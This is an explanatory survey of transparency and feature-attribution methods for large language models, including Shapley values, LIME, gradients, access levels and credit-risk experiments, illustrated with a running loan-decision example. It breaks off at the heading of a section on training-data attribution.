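# Which Transparency Methods Work for Large Language Models?

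## What does transparency mean, and what is different about language models?

Transparency in machine learning means giving people the information they need to understand what a model can do, how it works and when to rely on it. A machine-learning model is a program that learned its behavior from examples, so nobody can find out what it does by reading rules that a programmer wrote. Until a few years ago, most models did one narrow job, like sorting photographs or scoring loan applications, and researchers designed transparency methods for those models. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write open-ended text on almost any subject, so it is not obvious which of the older methods still work on them.

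The definition follows Liao and Wortman Vaughan's *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a Microsoft research roadmap that framed the question roughly as it is framed today. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition, and some writers use a narrower one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, ties transparency to how far people can inspect and understand a model's internals, decision processes and outputs, which mostly means methods for interpreting the model. That leaves out a good deal. For example, a bank that wants to know whether anyone has tested a model on applications written in Spanish needs an honest document rather than access to the model's internals.

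The roadmap separates functional understanding, knowing what a model does and where it fails, from mechanistic understanding, knowing how its parts and processes produce the result. Most drivers understand a car functionally, while a mechanic also understands how its parts make it run. Interpretability and explainability are also common terms in this literature, often used as synonyms. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that, traditionally, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its inner workings directly, while explainability covers the extra methods people need when a model is too complex for that.

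### Four approaches, applied to a loan classifier

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. It takes ten numbers from an application form, including income, existing debt and years in the current job, and returns one number, the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if the probability is above 0.8.

Documentation is the simplest way to make this classifier transparent. Its developer writes down which past loans it learned from and what it is and isn't for, often in a standard format called a model card. A published evaluation reports how often the classifier was right when tested on old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. Ideally, the results are broken down by group, because a good average can hide poor results for some applicants, such as those under 25.

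An explanation describes how the classifier reached its results. The most common form is feature attribution, which gives each of the ten inputs a score that measures how much it contributed to one applicant's result. LIME and SHAP are the best-known techniques. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case, so that people can read the simple model instead.

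The fourth approach is to communicate uncertainty. Scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both lead to a loan, but a loan officer might want a second look at the first applicant. The scores are a good guide to who needs a second look only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten applicants who score 0.9 repay.

All of this is fairly easy because the classifier is simple. It has ten inputs and one output, the same form always produces the same score, and it does one job. One team built it from a table of past loans that an auditor can inspect.

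### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d", in an example from Dobriban's *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token t:

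P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

If the text so far ends with "Recommendation:", a model might give "approve" a probability of 0.7, "decline" 0.2, and all other continuations a combined 0.1. Because the next word is sampled from these probabilities, ten runs of the same prompt will produce, on average, two answers that start with "decline".

Dobriban points out that a classifier is formally a special case of the same thing, since it also assigns probabilities to possible outputs. But a classifier's outputs are a short list of classes, while a language model's are all the texts it could write. The bank's classifier had two possible outputs, lend or don't lend. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers that are 200 tokens long.

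The probabilities come from a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the network on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but needs post-training to become a useful assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the main post-training techniques: further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a math problem. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is difficult to determine how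 far that text is evidence of what the model actually did.

People usually use a language model through an application that adds other components. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot user who asks for a web search. A separate program runs the search and pastes the results into the prompt, under an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content:". The model then receives several pages of text, although the user typed only one line. Applications may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, or connect it to tools such as a calculator or a booking service.

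A question about transparency can be about the base model, an adapted model (the base model after further training, or steered by instructions in its prompt), or the application that people use. The answer for one may not hold for the others. For example, a developer's test of an adapted model doesn't cover the documents that a bank later feeds into it.

### The same loan decision with a language model

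Suppose the bank now replaces its classifier with a tool built on a language model. A loan officer pastes in the application form, three payslips and a letter from the applicant explaining a missed payment, and asks for a recommendation with reasons.

A language model's input is a few thousand tokens instead of ten fixed boxes. The tokens differ for every applicant, and a list of scores for all of them would be hard to read. Tokens also can't be matched from case to case as the income box could, because the same word can refer to different things. For example, "missed" may refer to a loan payment in one letter and a bus in the next. The output is a page of text instead of one number. It contains a recommendation, some reasons and perhaps advice, so anyone who wants an explanation must first choose which part to explain.

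The same prompt can also produce different answers, and sampling is only part of the cause. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should match exactly, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

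The texts differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the choice between two close candidates. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the software ran more slowly than the standard version. Variation at temperature zero is therefore an engineering choice that providers could reverse. Until they do, an auditor who reruns a disputed loan application may get a different answer.

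Language models also perform a wide range of tasks. The officer can use the same tool to summarize the bank's lending policy, draft the refusal letter or check a sum, and no single accuracy figure covers all of these. Liao and Wortman Vaughan raise a deeper version of this problem, which they call "one model versus many models". If the network uses different internal processes for different tasks, an account of how it adds up payslips may not explain how it drafts letters, and researchers would have to study each task separately.

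Responsibility is also spread across several parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organizations do it and everyone else adapts what they sell or give away. In the bank's case, an AI company might train the base model and post-train it, a software firm might train it further on lending documents, and the bank's own staff might write the standing instructions. The loan officer adapts it again with every prompt. Each party knows its own part, but the AI company may also update the model without giving details, which can change the tool's answers even when nobody at the bank has changed anything.

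The last difference is the training data. The classifier learned from a table with one row per loan. A large language model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens, or more than a trillion. The text comes from broad sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and often lacks thorough documentation. Nobody can read all of it to see what the model might have learned about borrowers.

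### What people can see decides which methods they can use

The bank could inspect the inner workings of its classifier. With a language model, the choice of method depends heavily on how much access one has to the model, and writers on the subject usually distinguish three levels.

| Level of access | What the investigator has | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only ("black-box") | Prompts and answers, sometimes the chain of thought | Test scores; changing the prompt and comparing the answers; asking the model to explain itself; checking whether repeated answers agree |
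| Token probabilities ("grey-box") | Also the probability of each token in the answer | Measuring how each part of the prompt raised or lowered the probability of an answer; uncertainty estimates based on the probabilities |
| Weights and training data ("white-box") | The network itself and what it learned from | Attribution methods that use the network's internal calculations; reading neurons and activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input); tracing an output to training examples |

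Each level includes the methods of the levels above it in the table, but the borders between levels are not firm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts limited access to activations as grey-box, along with token probabilities, and treats facts about the training data as separate from access to the model. This separation is useful in practice because some developers let anyone download a model's weights but release little about its training data. An outsider can study the neurons of such a model but cannot trace an answer to its source in the data.

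*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" differently. There, it describes the access of a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs, standing instructions, retrieved documents and record of tool use, but not the weights. The bank is in this position, and for many of its questions those records will be more useful than token probabilities. For example, if the tool refused an applicant because the software had fetched last year's lending policy, the bank will be able to see that in the log.

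Current third-party evaluations typically rely on text-only access, the most limited kind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies. Companies have commercial reasons for restricting access. Charnock and colleagues note that a skilled outsider could use even token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. They also describe a compromise in which an outsider runs some of the grey-box and white-box methods through a controlled interface without ever holding the weights.

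### The 2023 roadmap

When Liao and Wortman Vaughan reviewed the four older approaches in August 2023, they were most doubtful about explanation. They wrote that "most current XAI [explainable AI] techniques cannot be easily applied to LLMs." First, language models are so large and complex that nobody can interpret them directly, and some techniques for explaining a model after the fact become infeasible. Second, their internals and training data are often unavailable, which rules out some attribution methods and makes it impossible to show influential training examples. Third, their inputs and outputs are so varied that a surrogate is hard to build. The journal version, Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2024), appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

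These reasons are not equally strong. The point about access doesn't apply to the company that trained the model, and applies only in part to someone who has downloaded the weights. The point about size is partly about cost, which changes. The difficulty with surrogates is more fundamental, because it would remain even for an investigator who had every weight and every training document. But it is smaller when the question is narrow. Someone who asks only why "approve" was more probable than "decline" is treating the language model as a classifier with two outputs, and the roadmap accepts that feature attribution can be adequate for classifying text. Its doubts are about more complex tasks, such as answering questions about a document.

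The roadmap supports its claim with argument and citations, but includes no experiment measuring how often the old techniques fail on a language model. In later reviews, Atakishiyev and colleagues still describe language models as black boxes, and *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, reports significant deficiencies in the tools for explaining generative AI. But reviews that repeat one another's conclusions add little evidence, so the claim needs checking one method at a time.

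The roadmap offers three criteria for that purpose. A good explanation should be reasonably faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for what that person is trying to do. Liao and Wortman Vaughan want these criteria to apply to every kind of transparency, including documents and test scores.

Faithfulness is the criterion people most easily confuse with another property, plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's tool refuses an applicant and gives a high level of debt as the reason. Any loan officer would find that plausible, but if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, the explanation is unfaithful. Language models make this confusion more likely than classifiers did, because they learned to produce plausible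 text and will give a reason whenever someone asks for one.

The roadmap reproduces an example from tests of an early version of GPT-4. Asked to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, the model used the masculine noun and, when questioned, explained that the masculine is usually the default. It then listed some professions, including teacher, whose default form is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine noun and gave the same rule about defaults as its reason. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but they can't both describe how the model chooses a noun.

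Faithfulness isn't enough, though. The two authors cite an earlier study they did with collaborators, in which people saw the complete internals of a simple linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Although this explanation was as faithful as possible, the people who saw it became worse at catching the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

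The roadmap discusses prompts that get a model to reason step by step and plugins that order groceries, but it predates two developments that change what there is to explain. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, and the use of agents, which are models that pursue a goal through many steps using tools, has spread. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes how explaining an agent differs from explaining a classifier. A classifier is a fixed function, y = f(x), and an explanation of it links one input to one output. An agent's run is a sequence of states, actions and observations, and its success depends on the whole sequence. The paper's experiment is small, with a few dozen tasks on each of two benchmarks, so the distinction is more important than the results.

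Suppose an agent at the bank fetches the applicant's credit report, reads the payslips, calculates the ratio of debt to income and writes the refusal letter, but mistakes a monthly salary for a yearly one when it reads the payslips. Feature attribution on the letter might correctly identify the ratio as the decisive number. But the mistake happened two steps before the letter, and to find it someone has to read the record of the run.

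## Can an answer be explained by the parts of the prompt that mattered?

Feature attribution scores each part of a prompt by its influence on the output, and usually presents the result by highlighting the influential words or sentences. Researchers have adapted most of the older scoring techniques to language models. They work best when the output is a single number, such as the probability of the word "decline", and are harder to apply and interpret when the output is a page of text.

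Suppose the bank's tool receives a prompt with three sentences. A is "The applicant's job contract ends in March." B is "Our policy is to decline anyone whose contract ends within six months." C is "The applicant prefers to be contacted by email." The number to explain is the probability that the model answers "decline". An investigator runs the model on every combination of the sentences and gets these invented results:

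| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|
| None, B, C, or B and C | 0.10 |
| A, or A and C | 0.20 |
| A and B, or all three | 0.80 |

The policy makes no difference until the prompt also contains a fact that it applies to.

### How the techniques score the sentences

LIME makes altered copies of the input, usually by deleting random words or sentences, then runs the model on each copy and records the output. It fits a simple surrogate model to these results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like the original. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the scores.

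Fitting the surrogate to all eight combinations of the three sentences, with equal weight on each combination, gives −0.05 + 0.40a + 0.30b, where a is 1 if the prompt contains A and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the same for B. Because a weighted sum can't represent a sentence that matters only when another is present, the surrogate predicts 0.65 for the full prompt, when the true figure is 0.80, and −0.05 for an empty prompt, which isn't a possible probability.

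The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the sentences. The formula for the score of part i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of parts that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, n is the total number of parts and v is the output when the prompt contains only the parts in the set. The sum runs over every such S. The second bracket is what i adds to S, and the first makes the total equal to an average over every order in which someone could add the parts. Three sentences have six orders:

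| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.70, the difference between the full prompt (0.80) and the empty one (0.10). This property is called efficiency. Shapley values also give equal scores to parts that always contribute equally, and zero to a part that never changes anything, like C. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that has all these properties and also satisfies a rule about adding games together. The simpler method, deleting one sentence at a time, gives 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, a total of 1.30, because it counts their joint effect twice.

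But the scores 0.40 and 0.30 don't show that B matters only when A is present. Suppose that in a different prompt, A alone gives 0.50, B alone gives 0.40 and the two together give 0.80. Each sentence now works without the other, yet the Shapley values are again 0.40 and 0.30. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to measure the interaction, which is the effect of the pair beyond the sum of the two separate effects. In the original example, the interaction is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60, and half of it is included in each sentence's Shapley value.

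SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to a sample of subsets of the prompt's parts, much as LIME does. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies KernelSHAP to models that read both images and text, explains that the sampling favors very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see. With the right weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

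Gradient methods use the network's own calculations to score each token's importance. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient measures how quickly the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Some methods use the size of the gradient as the token's score, while others multiply the gradient by the embedding.

To see the weakness of this, imagine that each sentence has a dial from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and that the probability of "decline" is 0.10 + 0.10a + 0.60ab. At the full prompt, the gradient is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, the same as deleting one sentence at a time. At the empty prompt it is 0.10 and 0, so the answer depends on where one measures. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, deals with this by starting from a neutral input, the baseline, and averaging the gradient along a straight line to the real one:

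scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for i along the line

In the example this gives 0.40 and 0.30, which again add up to 0.70. These match the Shapley values because of the simple formula used here, but the two methods can differ on a real network.

Modern language models use the transformer architecture, which updates each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights set the proportions of the mix, so researchers displayed them as a ready-made map of which tokens mattered. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that these weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that whether the weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation and how it is tested, as *Probabilistic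 Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Few people now treat the weights as an explanation on their own. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes attention-based methods as simple but often unreliable, and gradients and perturbation (changing the input and watching the output) as stronger signals.

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's decision. Such an explanation has no scores. To find one, a program proposes small edits, runs the model on each edited prompt, and keeps the smallest edit that changes the answer. If the bank's tool declines whenever the probability exceeds 0.50, changing "March" to "March of next year" might change the decision. Removing the policy (B) would also change it, since that lowers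 the probability to 0.20. Both explanations are correct, but only the first is about the applicant. Users can also ask a model to write its own counterfactual, but that is only a prediction until someone runs the edited prompt.

### Different techniques often disagree

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that much of this disagreement comes from choices that users rarely see, such as how to define a part's absence, which baseline to use, and which altered inputs count as close to the original. It is then usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because each one addresses a slightly different question about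 the model. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

This is a good argument for reporting the choices, but some maps are still better than others. Some barely change when researchers randomize the network's weights, so they can't reflect what the network learned. Even a faithful map may not help a loan officer, and user studies are needed to test whether it does.

### What a prompt adds to the problem

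With a language model, the investigator must first decide which output to explain, such as a single token ("decline") or the whole answer. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach, which scores every prompt word against every answer word and then averages the scores. But function words such as "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than words with clear content, so the scores have to be put on a common scale before averaging.

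In one example, a user asked who was the president of France in 1250, and the model answered that there was no president in France in 1250. The words "There was no" depended mostly on "Who" and "president", while "president in France" depended on both "France" and "1250". A single average for the whole answer would lose this detail.

Even the probability of the whole answer may not be what the user cares about. "It is a positive review" and "the audience thinks the movie is great" mean much the same thing. If deleting a word from the prompt makes the model switch from the first to the second, the probability of the original wording falls sharply while the verdict stays the same. Attribution would mark the word as important even though it affected only the phrasing. One solution is to use a second model to compare the answers' meanings, but the scores then depend on that model's judgment too.

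Researchers also have to choose how to divide the prompt into parts. A token is often too small to mean anything, and a paragraph may be too big to be informative. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits math questions into sentences, multiple-choice questions at line breaks, and the model's reasoning at blank lines. These choices affect the scores. In tests by Shilpika and colleagues, the word "Sentence" at the start of a prompt scored high for most models but lower for GPT-Neo, which splits it into two tokens.

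Deleting text creates a different problem, because it may leave a prompt that nobody would write. Removing "not" from "The applicant has not missed a payment" reverses the meaning, while removing "payment" leaves the sentence incomplete. The model's reaction to an incomplete sentence may be poor evidence of how it used the original. Replacing the word with a blank or a different word avoids some of the damage, but the score then depends on the replacement.

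When part of the prompt is removed, the model may also fill the gap from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested whether removing the sentences that a method had marked as important would change biographies written by a language model. Removing them had a limited effect for every method, since the model could write plausible text from what it had learned in training. Low scores for the prompt can therefore mean that the answer came from training instead.

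Sampling adds noise. In the table of six orders, the first row uses the probability with A alone twice, once to calculate what A adds and again to calculate what B adds to A. The two uses cancel in the total. But if each value is estimated from sampled answers, the first might be 0.22 and the second 0.18, so they no longer cancel and the row adds up to 0.74 instead of 0.70.

The most obvious obstacle is computing time. Twenty sentences have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and an exact calculation runs the model on every one, so at one second per run it would take about 12 days for one answer. Wu and colleagues compare how the computation needed for the main techniques grows. The table applies their formulas to a prompt with 20 parts and an answer of 200 tokens. A forward run produces an output, and a backward run calculates gradients.

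| Technique | Forward runs | Backward runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one part at a time | 20 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 200 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 | 10,000 |
| LIME with 1,000 altered prompts | 1,000 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 0 |

In practice, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets or orders, but this is still slow. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* notes that an earlier SHAP-based method for comparing models' decisions with their explanations handled only about 100 samples. A variant based on LIME handled tens of thousands. Estimation takes even longer for models that reason at length before answering, because every run includes the reasoning.

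Finally, many prompts contain solved examples that show the model what to do. Suppose a prompt has two such examples, and the probability of the right answer is 0.90 with either or both of them but 0.30 with neither. Deleting one at a time gives each a score of zero, as if both were useless. Shapley values give each 0.30, which is more sensible but doesn't show that one example would have been enough. Scores for single tokens can also mislead. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of sentiment analysis, which found that the label words in the examples, such as "positive", collect information from the rest of the example and pass it on to the final prediction. A high score for a label may therefore reflect the review that came before it.

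### Which techniques carry over most easily

Wu and colleagues conclude that perturbation and gradients are relatively easy to extend to language models, while surrogates and decomposition are much harder. Perturbation only requires changing the prompt and observing the result, so it works even through a company's interface. Gradients require the weights, but the same automatic calculation works on any network. Researchers can apply it to a long answer by treating each token as a separate classification.

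A surrogate has to imitate the model near one input, and few simple, readable models can imitate one that writes text. Decomposition works backward through the network from the output, dividing the credit at each layer among the parts of the layer before it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best-known example, needs a rule for every type of layer. Models such as Llama and GPT differ in how they represent word positions and in the design of some layers, so a rule written for one may not suit the other.

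This was an argument rather than an experiment, and parts of it are out of date. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, to study which parts of a prompt matter when a language model designs algorithms. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies a related method to six models from the GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with up to 32 billion parameters. These methods still need special rules, so engineers have to develop them once for each architecture. Surrogates also become feasible when the investigator replaces the model's output text with a number, such as the probability of one answer.

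The most direct comparison is *XAI-Units* (2025), which adapts the idea of a unit test from software. It fine-tuned a language model so that the parts of the input that should matter were known in advance, then checked whether five attribution methods found them. Deleting one part at a time and sampling Shapley values worked best. Methods that use linear surrogates did less well because the model's behavior wasn't linear, though their scores were still reasonable. Sampling Shapley values took about ten times as long as the other methods, so it was tested on only 100 samples. For many purposes, then, simple deletion is the baseline that more elaborate methods need to beat.

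Outsiders can't calculate gradients for a closed model, so Wu and colleagues tried using an open model as a stand-in. They calculated attribution scores for 632 ChatGPT answers with the much smaller Vicuna-7B, then trained a classifier to detect invented facts from the pattern of scores. The classifier was right 70% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing and 73% for a fact-checking tool that used GPT-4. The scores are useful for detecting errors, but they can't explain why ChatGPT wrote an answer because they describe how Vicuna would have processed the text.

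### Adaptations from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods each address one or two of these difficulties. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) address sampling noise. They prove that Shapley values may not add up to the right total if the software generates a new answer each time it needs a subset's value. Reusing the first answer for each subset guarantees the right total and cuts the number of runs from about n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of parts. However, it also makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores more stable but doesn't guarantee the total.

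They also propose a shortcut, the sliding window, which tries every combination of a few neighboring parts while leaving the rest of the prompt in place. For 20 parts and a window of three, this takes about 144 runs instead of 1,048,576. But the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the value of the full set of parts, and two parts with identical roles can get different scores. In one of their counterexamples, the full set is worth 2 and the scores add up to only 1.25. The window would probably work badly for the bank if the policy and the contract date were on different pages, because it would never test what happens when both are missing.

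The experiment gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms and asked it to name the likely disease. A second model compared the meaning of each answer with that of the answer to the full list. Storing answers gave the scores closest to the standard Shapley values. Deleting one symptom at a time gave scores that agreed with those values less consistently, and the window method fell between the two. Because the experiment compared these shortcuts with the standard Shapley calculation on the same model, it shows how well they approximate Shapley values but doesn't test whether Shapley values describe the model faithfully.

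Shilpika and colleagues tackle the problem of deleted text. Their method never leaves a hole in the prompt. It asks how much more probable the answer is when the model knows a given token than when that token could be anything:

score = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with the token unknown) ]

To calculate the denominator, the software tries every token in the vocabulary at that position and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If the answer has a probability of 0.80 with the token and 0.20 without it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A negative score means that the answer would be more probable with some other token in that place.

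In one of their cases, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a "Passage: … Question: …" prompt about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the calculation showed that the model favored the ending of "Sentence" instead. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became coherent.

The researchers tested eight models on seven prompts, and compared their method with five others on six of the models. It usually did better than the others or came close. But seven prompts are too few to rank methods, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 50 tokens requires scoring five million variants. The researchers suggest trying only the most probable replacements, which would take far less.

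*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts SMILE, a descendant of LIME, to text generation. The software deletes words from the prompt, measures how much the answer's meaning changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results to score each word. Dehghani marked in advance which words ought to matter, then tested the method on GPT, Llama and Claude models with ten prompts and 64 altered copies of each. The scores separated the marked words from the others well, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this measures plausibility, since the scores were compared with a person's judgment of which words should matter.

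The evidence on faithfulness is less encouraging. With 32 altered prompts, the surrogate accounted for 71% of the variation in the GPT model's answers. With 256, this fell to 43%, and the figures for Llama and Claude fell to 24% and 27%. A weighted sum can fit a few points well by luck, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Adding meaningless symbols to the end of the prompt also changed which words counted as important. On a measure of overlap where 1 means no change, the three models scored between 0.44 and 0.62.

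*SPEX* (2025) looks for interactions like the one between A and B in long prompts. It can handle about 1,000 parts, up from about 20 with earlier methods for finding interactions. Most of the possible interactions in a real text have no effect, so SPEX can find the important ones from a limited sample of altered prompts. On long inputs, it was up to 20% better at reconstructing the model's outputs than methods that score each part separately.

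SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler and Agarwal, 2025) needs a tenth as many. Butler and Agarwal observe that when a group of parts has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually have effects too, as A does in the example. Their software fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from them. The trees are a surrogate, so this is further evidence that surrogates can work on language models if they are more complex than a weighted sum.

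It is less clear whether people would recognize these interactions as the right ones. *SPEX* reports that they matched human annotations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from multiple documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators only listed the relevant words, without grouping them. Matching such a list can confirm that the method found the right words, but not that it combined them correctly.

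When a model reasons before answering, the prompt may influence the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore builds a graph of how each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on earlier generated text, and traces the influence back to the prompt. The researchers deleted prompt sentences from most to least important and measured how fast the probability of the answer fell. In all 40 comparisons on two 8-billion-parameter models, the graph did better than scores that ignored the intermediate steps, by 11% on average. On math problems, the average gain was 16%.

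Gradient methods have also improved. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds a measure of how the gradient changes and reports the best results on five tests that delete or restore tokens. These tests are useful, but they also have the problem of broken prompts, and they tend to favor methods that define importance the same way the test does.

### When the model is used as a classifier

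Attribution is much simpler when a language model replaces the bank's old classifier. The input is a form with fixed fields and the output is one number, so SHAP needs little adaptation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) makes a similar case for financial texts when the model outputs a measure of risk, which Shapley values can divide among its sources.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. Each loan had 21 features, such as income, interest rate and the grade that LendingClub had given it. Three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, read the features as text and wrote the probability that the borrower would repay. They received no examples and no training on the task. The researchers compared the models with LightGBM, a standard method that combines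 many decision trees, which they trained on 80% of the loans.

LightGBM made better predictions than the three language models. Its ROC-AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma, 0.65 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a loan that was repaid a higher score than one that wasn't. Averaging LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

To limit computation, the researchers estimated Shapley values for only 250 loans, using four random orders of the features. The software "removed" a feature by replacing it with values from five typical borrowers, so the model always received a complete form. This took about 440 runs per loan, or 110,000 for each model. An exact calculation would have required evaluating more than two million subsets of features for a single loan.

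The models agreed on some of what mattered, but less than the paper's description of a "strong overlap" suggests. These are the average sizes of the Shapley values for five of the features:

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
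| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

Grade ranked first for all three language models but last among the ten features listed for LightGBM. Across those ten features, the rank correlation between LightGBM and each language model is close to zero. Part of this gap is an artifact of overlap between two features. A sub-grade of B3 implies a grade of B, so a model can get the grade from either feature, and LightGBM mostly used sub-grade. Counting the two together puts LendingClub's rating first for all four models. The models disagree more clearly about loan length, which was LightGBM's third most important feature and which the language models almost ignored.

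The direction of the effects differed too. A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM also uses the sub-grade, which already reflects most of the borrower's risk, so the additional effect of the interest rate may well be to raise the prediction. The language models' result sounds more sensible because lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a loan officer who judged the explanations by how sensible they sounded would prefer those of the less accurate models.

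The researchers also asked the language models whether each feature would help or hurt an application, and compared the replies with the Shapley values for two features. The replies matched for sub-grade. For the ratio of debt to income, all three models replied that a higher ratio hurts, but Gemma's Shapley values show that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. The abstract says the models' explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, while the detailed analysis says they often align, with notable exceptions. Two features are too few to settle which is right. The researchers also asked about each feature in general, so the replies may reflect what the models learned about lending in training rather than how they scored these 250 loans.

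## Can an answer be traced to the training data?

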